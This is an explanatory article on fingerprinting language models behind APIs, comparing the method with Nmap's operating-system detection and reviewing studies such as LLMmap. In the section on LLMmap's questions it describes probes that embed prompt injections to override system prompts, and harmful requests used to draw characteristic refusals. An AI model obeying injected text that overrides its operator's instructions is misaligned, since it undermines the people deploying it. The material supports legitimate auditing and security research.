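# Identifying the language model behind an API from its responses

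## How operating systems are identified remotely, and how language models are served

Language model fingerprinting tries to identify which language model produced a set of responses by examining those responses. A language model is a program that generates text, and most people who use one never have a copy of it. They send text to a company's server through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request work from another, and they receive text back. The provider states which model is running, but customers can't look at it directly and may want to check that statement. A developer may also suspect that a rival trained a model on the answers of the developer's model. In both cases, the responses are often the only evidence an outsider can collect.

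Network engineers in the 1990s faced a similar problem. They wanted to identify the operating system of a distant computer that an outsider normally could not log in to. A computer's replies to unusual messages often reveal which system it runs. The best-known tool for this is the scanner Nmap, and LLMmap, a tool for identifying language models, is named after it. Both fields use the terms "fingerprint" and "probe". A fingerprint is a pattern in a system's responses that helps tell it from other systems, and a probe is an input chosen because different systems answer it differently.

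### Why two systems answer the same packet differently

TCP/IP is the set of rules by which computers exchange data on the internet. The Internet Protocol (IP) moves small blocks of data, called packets, from machine to machine. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on top of IP and turns packets into a reliable, ordered stream of bytes between two programs. A port number identifies the program a packet is for, and a port is open if a program is listening there. Each TCP packet begins with a header that includes one-bit flags: SYN opens a connection, ACK acknowledges data, FIN ends a connection and RST (reset) aborts one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the rules in numbered documents called RFCs. IETF's *Transmission Control Protocol* (1981), or RFC 793, defined TCP for four decades. Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)* (2022), or RFC 9293, replaced it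 and incorporated its many amendments.

Operating system vendors write their own code to follow these rules, which leave some choices to them. One is the starting value of the time-to-live, a counter in every IP packet that each router lowers by one so that stray packets don't circulate forever. The starting value only has to be large enough for the packet to reach its destination. According to Nmap's documentation, most systems start at 32, 60, 64, 128 or 255, and targets are rarely more than 20 routers away. A packet that arrives with a value of 52 therefore probably started at 64.

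TCP also lets each operating system choose its window, the number of bytes a machine is prepared to receive before it acknowledges any. Nmap's developers know of more than 80 values that systems send. *Remote OS detection via TCP/IP Stack FingerPrinting* (Fyodor, 1998), in which Nmap's author first described the method, reported that only IBM's AIX used a window of 16,165, so that value alone identified it.

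TCP options, which are optional fields at the end of the header, reveal even more about the operating system. RFC 9293 makes only three compulsory. Others, such as timestamps, improve performance, but vendors may leave them out. RFC 793 also didn't require options to appear in a particular order. Fyodor found that Solaris and a 1998 version of Linux returned the same options with the same values, but in a different order. Two machines can communicate despite these differences, so vendors have little reason to make the same choices.

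Some systems also violate the TCP standard. Linux versions before 2.0.35 copied an undefined flag from the incoming packet into their reply, a bug that Fyodor had not seen in any other system. According to Nmap's *TCP Maimon Scan (-sM)*, a packet with the FIN and ACK flags set should always get a reset in reply, but many systems descended from BSD Unix drop it without replying if the port is open. If such a bug doesn't harm ordinary traffic, developers have little reason to fix it quickly, so it can help an observer identify the system for years.

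### Nmap's probes

Nmap sends up to 16 probes. Six are SYN packets sent to an open port exactly 100 milliseconds apart, with varying window sizes and a different set of options in each. The timing matters because several tests measure how numbers in the replies grow. Every TCP connection starts from an initial sequence number, and Nmap computes the differences between the six it receives, the greatest common divisor of those differences, and the average rate at which the sequence numbers increase. Many old systems always increased the number by multiples of 64,000. Timestamps in the replies increase 2, 100, 200 or 1,000 times a second, depending on the system.

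Two more probes are echo requests, the messages that the "ping" command sends. The first carries a code of nine where the standard calls for zero, and some systems wrongly copy that code into the reply. Another probe tests for congestion signalling, a feature that some systems lack. Six further TCP packets carry odd combinations of flags. Three go to an open port and three to a closed one. The last probe is a packet of UDP, a simpler alternative to TCP, that contains the letter C 300 times and goes to a closed port. The target should return an error message that quotes part of the packet, and systems differ in how much they quote and how badly they garble it.

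Nmap then writes down dozens of attributes of the replies in a compact code, and that record is the fingerprint.

### A packet that should get no answer

One probe sends a packet with only the FIN flag to a port where a web server is listening. FIN normally ends a connection, but here no connection exists. RFC 793 requires the machine to send a reset if the port is closed. For a listening port, it says "you are unlikely to get here, but if you do, drop the segment", so the machine should not reply. Fyodor found that Microsoft Windows, Cisco devices, HP-UX, IRIX and several others sent a reset anyway.

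Fyodor's published template for IRIX, Silicon Graphics' Unix system, can be compared with a fingerprint in Nmap's documentation that was taken from a Linux machine in 2009. The later version of Nmap tests the same rule with a packet that has no flags set.

| What the observer looks at | IRIX 6.2–6.4 | Linux machine, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Window in the reply to a SYN | 49,152 or 61,226 bytes | 32,768 bytes |
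| Order of options in that reply (padding left out) | segment size, window scale, timestamp | segment size, timestamp, window scale |
| "Don't fragment" bit in that reply | off | on |
| Steps between initial sequence numbers | multiples of 800 | no common step |
| Packet without flags to an open port | reset | silence |
| Length of the error message from a closed UDP port | 56 bytes | 356 bytes |

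In the final row, IRIX quotes the minimum of the probe that the standards allow, while Linux quotes all of it. No single row identifies a system, but together the rows leave very few systems that could have produced either column. The window sizes are the least reliable values here, because the Linux machine was scanning itself, and a connection that never leaves the machine has unusual settings.

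A reset is also better evidence than silence, because the target's network code has to produce a reset, whereas silence may come from a firewall or a lost packet. Nmap's *TCP FIN, NULL, and Xmas Scans (-sF, -sN, -sX)* names Windows among the major systems that reply when they should not. Yet Nicholls (2011), in a post to Nmap's development mailing list, quoted a database entry for Windows Server 2008 R2 that records no reply on this test, and none on three other tests where the standard requires a reset. A firewall that discards odd packets would explain all four results, and then the silence would not be evidence of how Windows handles those packets. Fyodor allowed for this by not counting a missing reply against a match in his templates where practically every system replies to the probe.

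### Matching against the database

To name a system, Nmap compares the new fingerprint with thousands of reference fingerprints from machines of known identity. Nmap's *OS Matching Algorithms* gives the rule. Each test has a weight in points, and for each reference fingerprint

score = (points for the tests that match) ÷ (points for the tests that both fingerprints contain).

A score of 1.00 is a perfect match. When the Linux machine above is compared with the database entry for Apple's Mac OS X Server 10.2.8, none of the six tests of option order (20 points each) or the six window tests (15 points each) match. Neither system replies when a packet without flags reaches an open port, and that match earns 80 points. Counting only these tests, the score is 80 ÷ (120 + 90 + 80), or about 0.28. A quite different system can therefore earn a fair number of points because both systems follow the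 same rule.

An Nmap score of 0.95 means that the tests carrying 95% of the points agreed. Nmap's documentation describes the score as the probability of a match, but this does not mean that the answer is right 95% of the time. Fyodor (2007) told a questioner on the mailing list that he had chosen the weights himself and adjusted them according to what seemed to work. The only way to learn how often a given score is right is to scan many machines of known identity and count the errors.

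For IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, Nmap uses a statistical classifier instead. It turns the replies into a list of numbers x and holds a list of coefficients w for each class of operating system. For each class, it computes the sum of the products, s = w · x, and converts it to a score between 0 and 100 with the formula 100 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). The class with the highest score is the candidate. Some class always has the highest score, even when the target's operating system is not in the database, so Nmap also checks for novelty. It measures how far x lies from the average of the candidate class, with each dimension scaled by how much it normally varies. It reports a match only if this distance is below 15 and the two best scores are not within 10% of each other. In one scan of a Mac running OS X 10.6.8, the correct class scored 61% with a novelty of 1.00, and the runner-up scored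 10% with a novelty of 18.

A single operating system may need several reference fingerprints. Some Windows XP machines, for example, answer with a window of 62,500 and others with 64,240, perhaps because of a network driver or the amount of memory. Different systems can also share a fingerprint. A vendor may release a new version without changing the network code, or a printer and a network switch from different companies may contain the same embedded system. Even a perfect match then doesn't identify one system, so Nmap prints a range or a list of possibilities.

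### Banners and passive observation

A much easier way to learn what a machine runs is to read its banner, a line of text naming the software, which many services send when someone connects. In 1998 Fyodor connected to a Japanese university's computer and received the name and version of its operating system before the login prompt. The banner from the search engine HotBot's web server named Microsoft's software. Banners are convenient and sometimes correct, but an administrator can switch them off, and Fyodor pointed out that they are trivial to falsify. To change a fingerprint, the administrator has to change how the network code behaves.

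The banner and fingerprint can also disagree when no one is being deceptive. Nmap's developers give the example of a firewall that forwards web traffic to a Windows server behind it. The fingerprint correctly identifies the firewall, the banner indicates Windows, and Nmap reports the two results separately. Machines along the route can also alter a signal. Operating systems differed in the "type of service" field, but Nmap's developers removed two tests of it in 2008 because intermediate machines rewrote the field often enough to make identification worse.

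All the methods so far, apart from banner reading, are active fingerprinting, in which the observer chooses the inputs. In passive fingerprinting, the observer only sees outputs that a system produced for someone else. The program p0f works this way, listening to traffic as it passes. FreeBSD's *pf.os*, a signature file in p0f's format, records the window, the initial time-to-live, the "don't fragment" bit, the size of the opening packet and the order of the options. Nmap uses much the same features. Passive fingerprinting sends the target nothing that could alert it, but the observer is limited to ordinary traffic, which rarely contains a FIN packet to a port with no connection.

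### Hiding the differences

A defender can try to remove the differences that identify a system. Smart, Malan and Jahanian built a "fingerprint scrubber", described in *Defeating TCP/IP Stack Fingerprinting* (2000). It is a gateway that sits between a network and the internet and rewrites the traffic. It puts TCP options into one standard order, adds a random number to the sequence numbers of each connection, cuts the data quoted in error messages to eight bytes, and clears unusual header bits. It also tracks connections and discards TCP packets that neither belong to one nor properly open one, so the FIN probe never reaches the machines behind it.

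Smart and colleagues tested the scrubber by scanning laboratory machines running FreeBSD, Solaris, Windows NT and Linux, as well as a number of public websites and campus machines. Nmap identified every host when the scrubber was absent, but could not come close to identifying them when it was in place. For a FreeBSD machine, it offered 14 guesses from three vendors, all wrong. With every function switched on, the scrubber carried 87.00 megabits per second, a negligible drop from the 87.06 carried by a plain gateway on the same hardware.

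The scrubber worked well against the Nmap of 2000, but that program had no reference fingerprints of scrubbed machines. Smart and colleagues reordered the options rather than removing them, because some improve performance, so an observer can still see which options a system supports. TCP implementations also recover from lost packets in different ways, and an observer can simulate a loss and measure the delay. Random pauses would hide this only a little and would slow the network down. The scrubber doesn't change banners, and it can't change headers inside an encrypted tunnel. Making every machine look like one particular system, such as the security-focused OpenBSD, would be harder still, because the imitation has to be right in many places at once. In general, a defender can easily remove a difference that has no function, but removing one that affects how well the system works involves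 a tradeoff.

*Protocol Scrubbing* (Watson, Smart and colleagues, 2004) later presented the fingerprint scrubber and a related gateway that rewrites ambiguous traffic so that an intrusion detector interprets it the same way the receiving machine will.

### What happens when a model answers a request

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The serving software picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If c is the prompt and x₁, …, xₙ are the tokens of an answer, the probability of that answer is

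P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

A language model defines a probability distribution over text, which is determined by its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An observer who sends the same prompt twice may get two different answers from the same weights, because each answer is a sample from the distribution. Learning the distribution can take many samples.

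Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The model gives each token i a raw score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores to probabilities proportional to exp(zᵢ / T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens differ by one point in raw score, the higher-scoring one is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at T = 1 and about 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. At T = 0, by convention, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

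Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, for the chosen token and a few alternatives. An observer then sees part of the distribution directly and needs fewer samples to estimate it.

A system prompt is text that the provider, or a company building a product on the model, places before the user's message. It sets the model's role, tone and rules, and users usually can't see it. It can also give the model a different name, so a model's statement about its identity is no more reliable than a banner.

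Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights and therefore its behaviour. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, for example four instead of sixteen. This saves memory and slightly shifts the model's output probabilities. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can pick up much of the teacher's behaviour without containing any of its weights.

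An endpoint is an address where a provider offers a named model to paying users. The serving settings are everything besides the weights that affects an endpoint's answers: the system prompt, the temperature, the numerical precision, the software that runs the model, and any retrieval step that adds documents to the prompt. Two endpoints can run identical weights under different settings and give noticeably different answers.

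## What it means to ask which model is behind an API

Asking which model is behind an API can mean at least four different things. A customer may want to check a provider's claim about which model it serves. A security tester may only want the name of the model inside a company's chatbot. A developer may suspect that a rival's model is a modified copy of its own, or that the rival trained on its model's answers. Evidence that settles one of these questions may be of little use in answering another.

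Researchers don't use the term "fingerprinting" consistently. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for methods that rely on traits a model already has, and uses "watermarking" for methods that plant a signal in the model. Other researchers use "fingerprinting" for planted signals too, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) groups planted signals and carefully chosen questions under "active fingerprinting". The narrower sense is more useful for an outsider, who has had no chance to plant a signal.

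### The four questions

**Identification** asks for the name of the model behind an endpoint. The observer needs a list of candidates and sample answers from each. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, describe an endpoint as something that takes a query q and returns an output

o ~ s(LLMᵥ(q)),

where v is the version of the model, s stands for the system prompt, sampling settings and any retrieval, and "~" means that the output is a random sample. The observer has to work out v without knowing s. In a closed-set test, which assumes that the true model is on the list, a match means only that the endpoint's answers look more like this candidate's than like any other's. An open-set test allows for the possibility that the true model is missing from the list.

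**Verification** starts from a provider's claim. The customer compares the endpoint's answers with those of a copy known to be genuine. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, write P_spec(y | x) for the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y | x) for the endpoint's probability. The test tries to refute the hypothesis that

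P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x that the customer might send.

A test that compares an endpoint's answers with those of a reference model can show that something differs, but not what. If it finds no difference, the endpoint may be serving the claimed model, or the customer may have collected too few answers. The test's false positive rate is the share of genuine endpoints it wrongly flags, and its power is the share of real substitutions it catches. Verification also requires reference answers from a genuine copy of the model. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. A proprietary model's reference answers ultimately come from its developer, so a customer can use them to check a reseller but has no independent way to check the developer.

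**Lineage** is where a model's weights came from. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of fingerprinting methods, counts a model as derived from another if it "inherits a substantial portion of its learned parameters". Copies, fine-tunes, quantised versions and merged models all qualify. The definition doesn't specify how much is "substantial", which matters when several models are merged. The original model's owner can examine it freely but may have only API access to the suspect model. A positive answer means that the suspect model's developer started from the owner's weights. The two models may no longer behave alike, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues warn in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* that comparing answers to handwritten or random prompts is not robust to later training and quantisation.

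The **distillation** question is whether the suspect's developer trained it on the teacher's outputs, regardless of where its weights came from. Similar answers are weak evidence of this, because two models may have learned from the same web pages, or the questions may be so easy that every good model answers them alike. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, uses the observation that a teacher tends to assign high probability to its student's outputs, with reference models to discount similarity that has other causes. The method needs questions close to the task on which the student trained.

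Huang and colleagues nevertheless define a single yes-or-no function that returns 1 if the suspect came from the other model through either modification or distillation. A result of 1 would not show whether anyone copied weights, which could matter a great deal in a dispute.

Different questions also favour different methods. LLMmap identifies the right version about 95% of the time on its own list of 42. Shao and colleagues tested it on lineage, using 149 model instances built from seven base models. It scored an AUC of 0.63, where AUC is the chance that a true pair of source and derivative scores higher than an unrelated pair, and guessing would give 0.5. The best method limited to API access reached 0.71, and two methods that use the weights directly exceeded 0.99. LLMmap's two results are compatible because identification requires telling a fine-tune apart from its parent, while lineage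 testing requires detecting that the two are related.

### What counts as the same model

Cai and colleagues count a smaller model from the same family, a quantised version, a fine-tuned variant and a model from another family as substitutes. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, exclude changes to temperature, decoding or reasoning effort, reasoning that a provider who charges by the token makes no extra profit from them. This argument concerns the provider's motives, but a customer whose application has stopped working properly may still feel cheated.

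Requiring identical output distributions would be too strict. Zhang and colleagues compared providers of the same open-weight model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. They attribute the differences to quantisation and low-level numerical software. Some of those providers may have cut precision without telling anyone, but few customers would call a different numerical library a substitution. A verification test therefore needs a stated tolerance, or a reference that runs under the same settings as the endpoint.

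The table takes an endpoint that advertises model M and gives the true answer to each question in five hard cases.

| What the endpoint serves | Identification: which model is it? | Verification: is it the advertised M? | Lineage: do the weights descend from M's? | Distillation: did it train on M's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M's weights at lower precision | M, unless the list has an entry for each precision | No, if the provider advertised full precision | Yes | No |
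| M's weights with a new system prompt | M | Yes, although the answers differ from the reference | Yes, they are identical | No |
| A light fine-tune of M | The fine-tune, or "none of these" if it is not listed | No | Yes | Only if M wrote the fine-tuning data |
| A router that sends some requests to a smaller model | Two models, so no single name is right | Only for some requests | Yes for M; the smaller model needs its own test | The smaller model needs its own test |
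| A student with separate weights, trained on M's answers | The student, or "none of these" if it is not listed | No | No | Yes |

A test may well fail to tell a model from its close relatives. LLMmap was least reliable on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, mainly because it confused the model with relatives such as Smaug, a fine-tune from another company. That error hardly matters to a tester looking for the known weaknesses of a model family, but it matters to a customer who paid for the original and got a fine-tune instead.

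DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on answers from its own R1 model, so the starting weights and the teacher come from different models. Shao and colleagues classify the model as part of the Qwen lineage, which is correct for the weights, but a distillation test should point to R1.

The router case needs a number as well as a name. If P is the advertised model's distribution, R the substitute's, and ε the share of requests that the provider diverts, then the customer's answers come from

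Q = (1 − ε)P + εR.

ε measures the extent of substitution, from 0 for honest service to 1 for full substitution. A verdict of "substituted" doesn't include ε, which a customer seeking a refund would probably want to know.

### How far the comparison with operating systems holds

Identifying an operating system remotely depends on five assumptions. Inputs have a standard response, implementations differ from it in their own ways, and a given version differs in the same way wherever it is installed. There are also few enough versions to catalogue, and the differences are incidental to what the system does.

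Language models have no equivalent of the RFCs, which specify how network software should respond, so a request for a poem has no correct reply. Pasquini and colleagues compare refusals of harmful requests to the error messages that malformed packets provoke, since models with safety training usually refuse but word the refusal differently. Requests for random numbers come closer to having a standard. A random digit should be a 7 one time in ten, and Zhang and colleagues' test uses the different ways models deviate from such rates. An observer can still build a database of model answers to compare against, just as Nmap matches replies against its database rather than the RFCs.

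Separately trained models have distinctive habits, but related models are harder to tell apart. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which text classifiers distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80%. When Cai and colleagues trained such classifiers to distinguish original models from quantised versions, accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Models from unrelated developers can also share the mistake of misidentifying themselves as GPT models. Responses from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identify it as GPT-4, and those from Upstage's SOLAR identify it as GPT-3. Pasquini and colleagues say such errors usually come from training on other models' outputs, often OpenAI's.

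Stability is a more serious problem. An operating system usually gives much the same reply to the same packet, while a language model samples its answers at random. More queries reduce the uncertainty from sampling, but they don't remove the effect of a hidden system prompt. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make exact comparison possible either. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts at temperature zero to several API services running Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the outputs never exactly matched those from local copies of the same models. The fingerprint is therefore a statistical tendency, known to be stable only over the range of settings that someone has tested.

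A catalogue could realistically cover every family of models, but not every version. Shao and colleagues note that the market has consolidated around a few well-known base models because training a large model from scratch is so expensive. But anyone can fine-tune or merge the open-weight ones, and no catalogue lists private fine-tunes. LLMmap lets users add models to its database without retraining the tool, much as Nmap's users submit new fingerprints, but somebody first needs access to a model whose identity is known.

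The last premise, that the departures are incidental, mostly doesn't hold for language models, and this can help the observer. A model's answers are the product, whereas the order of TCP options doesn't matter to anyone who uses the machine.

### Can a provider remove the fingerprint?

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that fingerprinting is "an inevitable consequence of the unique behaviors exhibited by different models". A provider that changes the answers enough to hide the model also changes what the model does. Blocking suspicious questions doesn't prevent identification, because the observer can ask ordinary ones. With 30 prompts drawn at random from a collection of everyday tasks, such as rewriting a sentence, LLMmap still identified models with about 90% accuracy.

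This is a good argument against filtering questions, but it is weaker against a provider that alters answers, because some of what distinguishes models has no value to users. Users don't need a model to favour particular digits, so a provider could answer requests for random numbers with a real random number generator. It could also standardise the wording of refusals. These habits are comparable to TCP option order. Shao and colleagues describe work by Kurian and colleagues in which a second model paraphrased every answer and effectively hid the first model's identity, and work by Nasery and colleagues in which attacks defeated existing fingerprints with little loss of usefulness. Shao and colleagues add that no existing attack is both fast and highly effective. So hiding a model involves a trade-off, as it did with the fingerprint scrubber, but "inevitable" is too strong.

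The argument also doesn't show that a model stays recognisable after further training. If the fingerprint depends on what the model does, a developer who retrains the model for a new purpose will change the fingerprint without trying to, which is a problem for lineage tests in particular.

### The cost of telling two versions apart

Suppose that every version really does answer some questions differently from every other. An observer may still be unable to afford enough queries to detect the difference. Zhang and colleagues use a standard result from statistics: with m independent answers to one prompt, the error of the best possible test between two known distributions P and R shrinks roughly as e^(−Im), where

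I = −min log Σ P(y)^(1−λ) R(y)^λ.

The sum is over all possible answers y, and the minimum is over λ between 0 and 1. The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. If they are identical, it equals 1 and I is zero, so no number of queries can distinguish them. If they differ at all, I is positive, so the claim that fingerprints are unavoidable is partly right, but I can be arbitrarily small.

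Suppose an observer asks two versions to flip a coin, and one answers "heads" 50% of the time and the other 60%. Then I is about 0.005, and about 900 answers are enough to bring the error below 1%. If the second version instead answers "heads" 51% of the time, the difference is one tenth as large, I is about 0.00005, and the same guarantee takes about 92,000 answers, roughly a hundred times as many.

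A better question can greatly reduce the number of answers needed to tell models apart. Zhang and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models of different sizes. Some requests for sequences of random symbols separated them with an AUC of at least 0.95 after a single answer, while a request for one coin flip didn't reach that level after 48 answers.

Routers raise the cost because most answers come from the right model. The favourable case is one in which the substitute often gives answers that the advertised model almost never gives. If a share q of the substitute's answers are of this telltale kind, then

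m = ln(1/δ) ÷ (εq)

queries are enough to catch the router with probability at least 1 − δ. When the provider diverts 10% of requests and half of the substitute's answers are telltale, 60 queries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Halving the diverted share doubles the cost. If the substitute gives no such answers, the cost can grow with 1/ε² instead, so halving the share quadruples it.

Zhang and colleagues simulated routers using real answers from 17 commercial and open models, which form 272 pairs of advertised model and substitute. When the two models' answers differed clearly enough, detecting the substitution typically took about 8 queries if the router diverted 40% of requests and about 64 if it diverted 5%, which almost anyone could afford. But 54 of the 272 pairs (20%) lacked a clear difference. In some of these, the advertised model's answers were unremarkable. Others paired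 close relatives, including models within the Qwen3 and GPT-4 families. Relatives are also a natural choice for a provider that wants to save money unnoticed, since a smaller or quantised model from the same family is cheaper to run and gives similar answers.

Some versions may be impossible to tell apart with an affordable number of queries, but one failed method doesn't show that two versions are indistinguishable. Cai and colleagues' classifiers couldn't separate original from quantised models using ordinary chat. Zhang and colleagues used random strings and found differences between providers of the same model, which they attribute partly to quantisation. The two studies used different models and endpoints, so they are only loosely comparable, but together they suggest that the cost of telling versions apart depends on the prompt as well as on the pair of models.

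## Identifying a model by its answers to chosen questions

The simplest probe is to ask a model what it is. When Pasquini and colleagues tried this, models often gave a plausible but wrong name.

### Why models give the wrong name

A model produces its own name the way it produces any other text, by continuing the prompt with likely words, so the name is right only if training or the prompt has made the right name likely. Of the 42 models that Pasquini and colleagues used to build LLMmap, only a small minority could give their own name or origin, and most of those gave just the family, such as Llama or Phi. Only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave its exact version.

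Some later models are better at naming their family. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes a test of four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They named the right family in 314 of 320 trials but never the exact model, so their answers are little help to a tester who needs to know which version of GPT or Claude is running.

A system prompt can also override the model's answer. Developers sometimes correct a wrong answer, too. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that seven of 27 models misidentified themselves. Users had earlier seen iFlytek's Spark name OpenAI as its developer, but it was not among the seven. By the time of the test, it answered every question about its identity with the same statement naming iFlytek.

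A third cause is text from other models in the training data. These are some of the false names that Pasquini and colleagues collected:

| Model | Name in its answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct (Alibaba) | DeepMind |
| falcon-40b-instruct (TII) | OpenAI |
| openchat_3.5 (OpenChat) | ChatGPT |
| DeciLM-7B-instruct (Deci) | MOSS, from a laboratory at Fudan University |
| gemma-1.1-7b-it (Google) | Jasper, GPT-3 |
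| aya-23-8B (Cohere) | Coral, another Cohere model |

Further training can also introduce such an error. A medical fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 named OpenAI as its developer, although the original correctly named Meta. Li, Zhuang and colleagues argue that false names come from hallucination rather than copying, because the models that gave them used words in different proportions from other models. This difference is good evidence that those models were not simply rebranded copies, but much weaker evidence about their training data, since a model can learn a name from another model's answers without picking up its style.

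False names are still common in 2026. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, asked 16 models 12 indirect questions, with up to three follow-ups each. One question asked which developer the sign at a future museum exhibit about the model would name. Depending on the model, 0% to 82% of conversations included a direct false claim of identity, and most of the false answers named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The rate can change sharply between releases. It fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. The exact rates are uncertain because several questions invited role play and another language model graded the conversations. Krishna and Jain checked some of its verdicts by hand and found that it did not consistently separate direct false answers from hedged or role-played ones.

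Agents, which are programs that let a model act through software tools, often correctly name the model they run on. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy servers that required a visiting agent to name its model before giving it something it was trying to obtain. The agents gave the true name at some point in 89% of runs and at least one false name in 32%. Many of the false names were retired versions of Claude and GPT. The servers rejected badly formed names and known false ones, so an agent often had several attempts, but even the first name was right in 76% of runs. Instructing the agents to give a fake name made their answers uninformative.

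### Why a wrong name can still help

A false answer can help to identify a model, as long as other models answer differently. For example, Phi-3-mini wrongly answers "GPT-4", which distinguishes it from its larger relative Phi-3-medium, which correctly answers "Phi". Google's Gemma models often answered that they could not reveal details of their internal architecture, a reply that no other model in the collection gave. Pasquini and colleagues found "Who created you?" the most useful question of this kind, because system prompts changed its answer less than the answer to "What's your name?"

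Questions about a model's training can also help identify it. Most models give a made-up figure when asked how large their training data is, but the figure tends to differ between models.

### Two requirements for a good probe

Pasquini and colleagues set two requirements for a probe. The first is that different models should answer it differently. If d measures how different two answers are, the best question by this standard is

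q* = arg max E[ d(LLMᵥ(q), LLMᵥ′(q)) ],

where E is the average over pairs of different versions v and v′, and "arg max" picks the question q for which that average is largest.

Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) show in *CAPTA* how much a question's wording matters. They asked four models to choose from the same six animals, repeating each question 20 times.

| Model | "Which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa?" | "Choose one African animal." |
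|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | lion 20 | giraffe 20 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | lion 20 | elephant 18, giraffe 2 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | lion 20 | zebra 17, lion 3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | lion 20 | lion 20 |

Let d be 1 if two models' answers differ and 0 if they are the same. For the first question, d averages 0 over the six pairs of models, so the question can't distinguish any of them. For the second, d averages about 0.96, and a single answer usually identifies the model. Capable models agree on the first question because it has a best answer, while the answer to the second depends only on preference.

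The second requirement is that one model should answer the same way under different settings. Here the best question is

q* = arg min E[ d(s(LLMᵥ(q)), s′(LLMᵥ(q))) ],

where the average is now over pairs of serving settings s and s′, and "arg min" picks the question with the smallest average. A request for a poem probably does badly on this, since a system prompt for a bank's assistant and one for a pet-care service would lead to very different poems. An easy factual question does well, but it fails the first requirement because every model gives the same answer.

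The formulas also score each question separately, but an observer needs a set of questions that work well together. A question that rarely helps may still separate two models that no other question separates. Pasquini and colleagues therefore chose their questions by measuring how accurately different sets identified models, rather than by computing these averages.

### LLMmap's eight questions

Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 candidate questions, some of which they wrote themselves and some of which ChatGPT generated. The candidates came from several families:

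- Questions about the model itself, such as who created it, how large its training data is and when that data ends.
- Harmful requests, which most models refuse in characteristic words. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, tends to restate the harmful task when it refuses, while GPT-4o does not.
- Questions on which safety training encourages a particular answer, such as whether climate change is a pressing issue. These produce longer replies than a refusal, so there is more text to compare.
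- Malformed inputs, such as a greeting that mixes English, French and Spanish. Models differ in the language they reply in.

Some candidates also contained a prompt injection, which is text meant to make a model ignore its earlier instructions. Adding one to a question about the model's creator raised accuracy by 4%, because it reduced the system prompt's influence on the answer. It had little effect on accuracy for harmful requests, which models refuse under almost any system prompt.

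Pasquini and colleagues used a greedy search to choose eight questions from 50, since testing every possible set would take about 537 million trials. They trained a classifier on the replies to each question alone and kept the question that gave the highest accuracy. They then tried every remaining question together with the first, kept the best pair, and continued adding one question at a time. Choosing eight this way takes 50 + 49 + … + 43 = 372 rounds of training. The search never drops a question once chosen, so it can miss the best set, and they don't claim that theirs is optimal. The final eight include four questions about the model itself, two on which safety training favours a particular answer, one harmful request and the mixed-language greeting. Three of the eight contain a prompt injection.

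Fewer questions may be enough for a short list of models. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (Kurian, Holland and Oesch, 2025) used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose three questions from a pool of 50. Those three questions correctly identified which of nine small models was answering in 169 of 180 attempts (93.9%), compared with 148 for three random questions. This test was easier than LLMmap's because the paper varied the sampling settings but not the system prompt.

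### How LLMmap turns replies into a name

Nmap can compare replies with its database value by value, but a language model's replies vary too much for that. LLMmap first uses an embedding model to convert each question and each reply to a list of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. LLMmap then joins each question's list to its reply's list and compresses the pair to 384 numbers. Including the question helps the classifier handle rephrased wording.

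The eight compressed lists then go through three layers of attention, an operation that mixes the lists and weights each one according to the content of all of them. A refusal can therefore count for more or less depending on the other replies. The order of the questions makes no difference. An additional list, whose starting values are learned in training, gathers the result, and a final layer converts it to a score for each of the 42 models. The classifier picks the model with the highest score. Apart from the embedding model, the classifier has about eight million adjustable numbers and takes up about 30 megabytes, so it runs on an ordinary computer.

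To train it, Pasquini and colleagues simulated applications with different settings. They wrote or collected 60 system prompts, for roles such as financial adviser or library assistant, and varied the temperature and a penalty on repeated words. About a fifth of the settings also added retrieved documents to the prompt or told the model to reason step by step. They ran each model under 75 settings, which produced 3,150 sets of eight replies.

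They split the components of these settings into two halves, one for training and one for testing, so that no system prompt or template in the test had appeared in training. The halves shared only one value, a temperature of zero. Without this split, the classifier could have learned how each model responds to particular system prompts, and its test accuracy would have been a poor guide to its accuracy on an application it had never seen.

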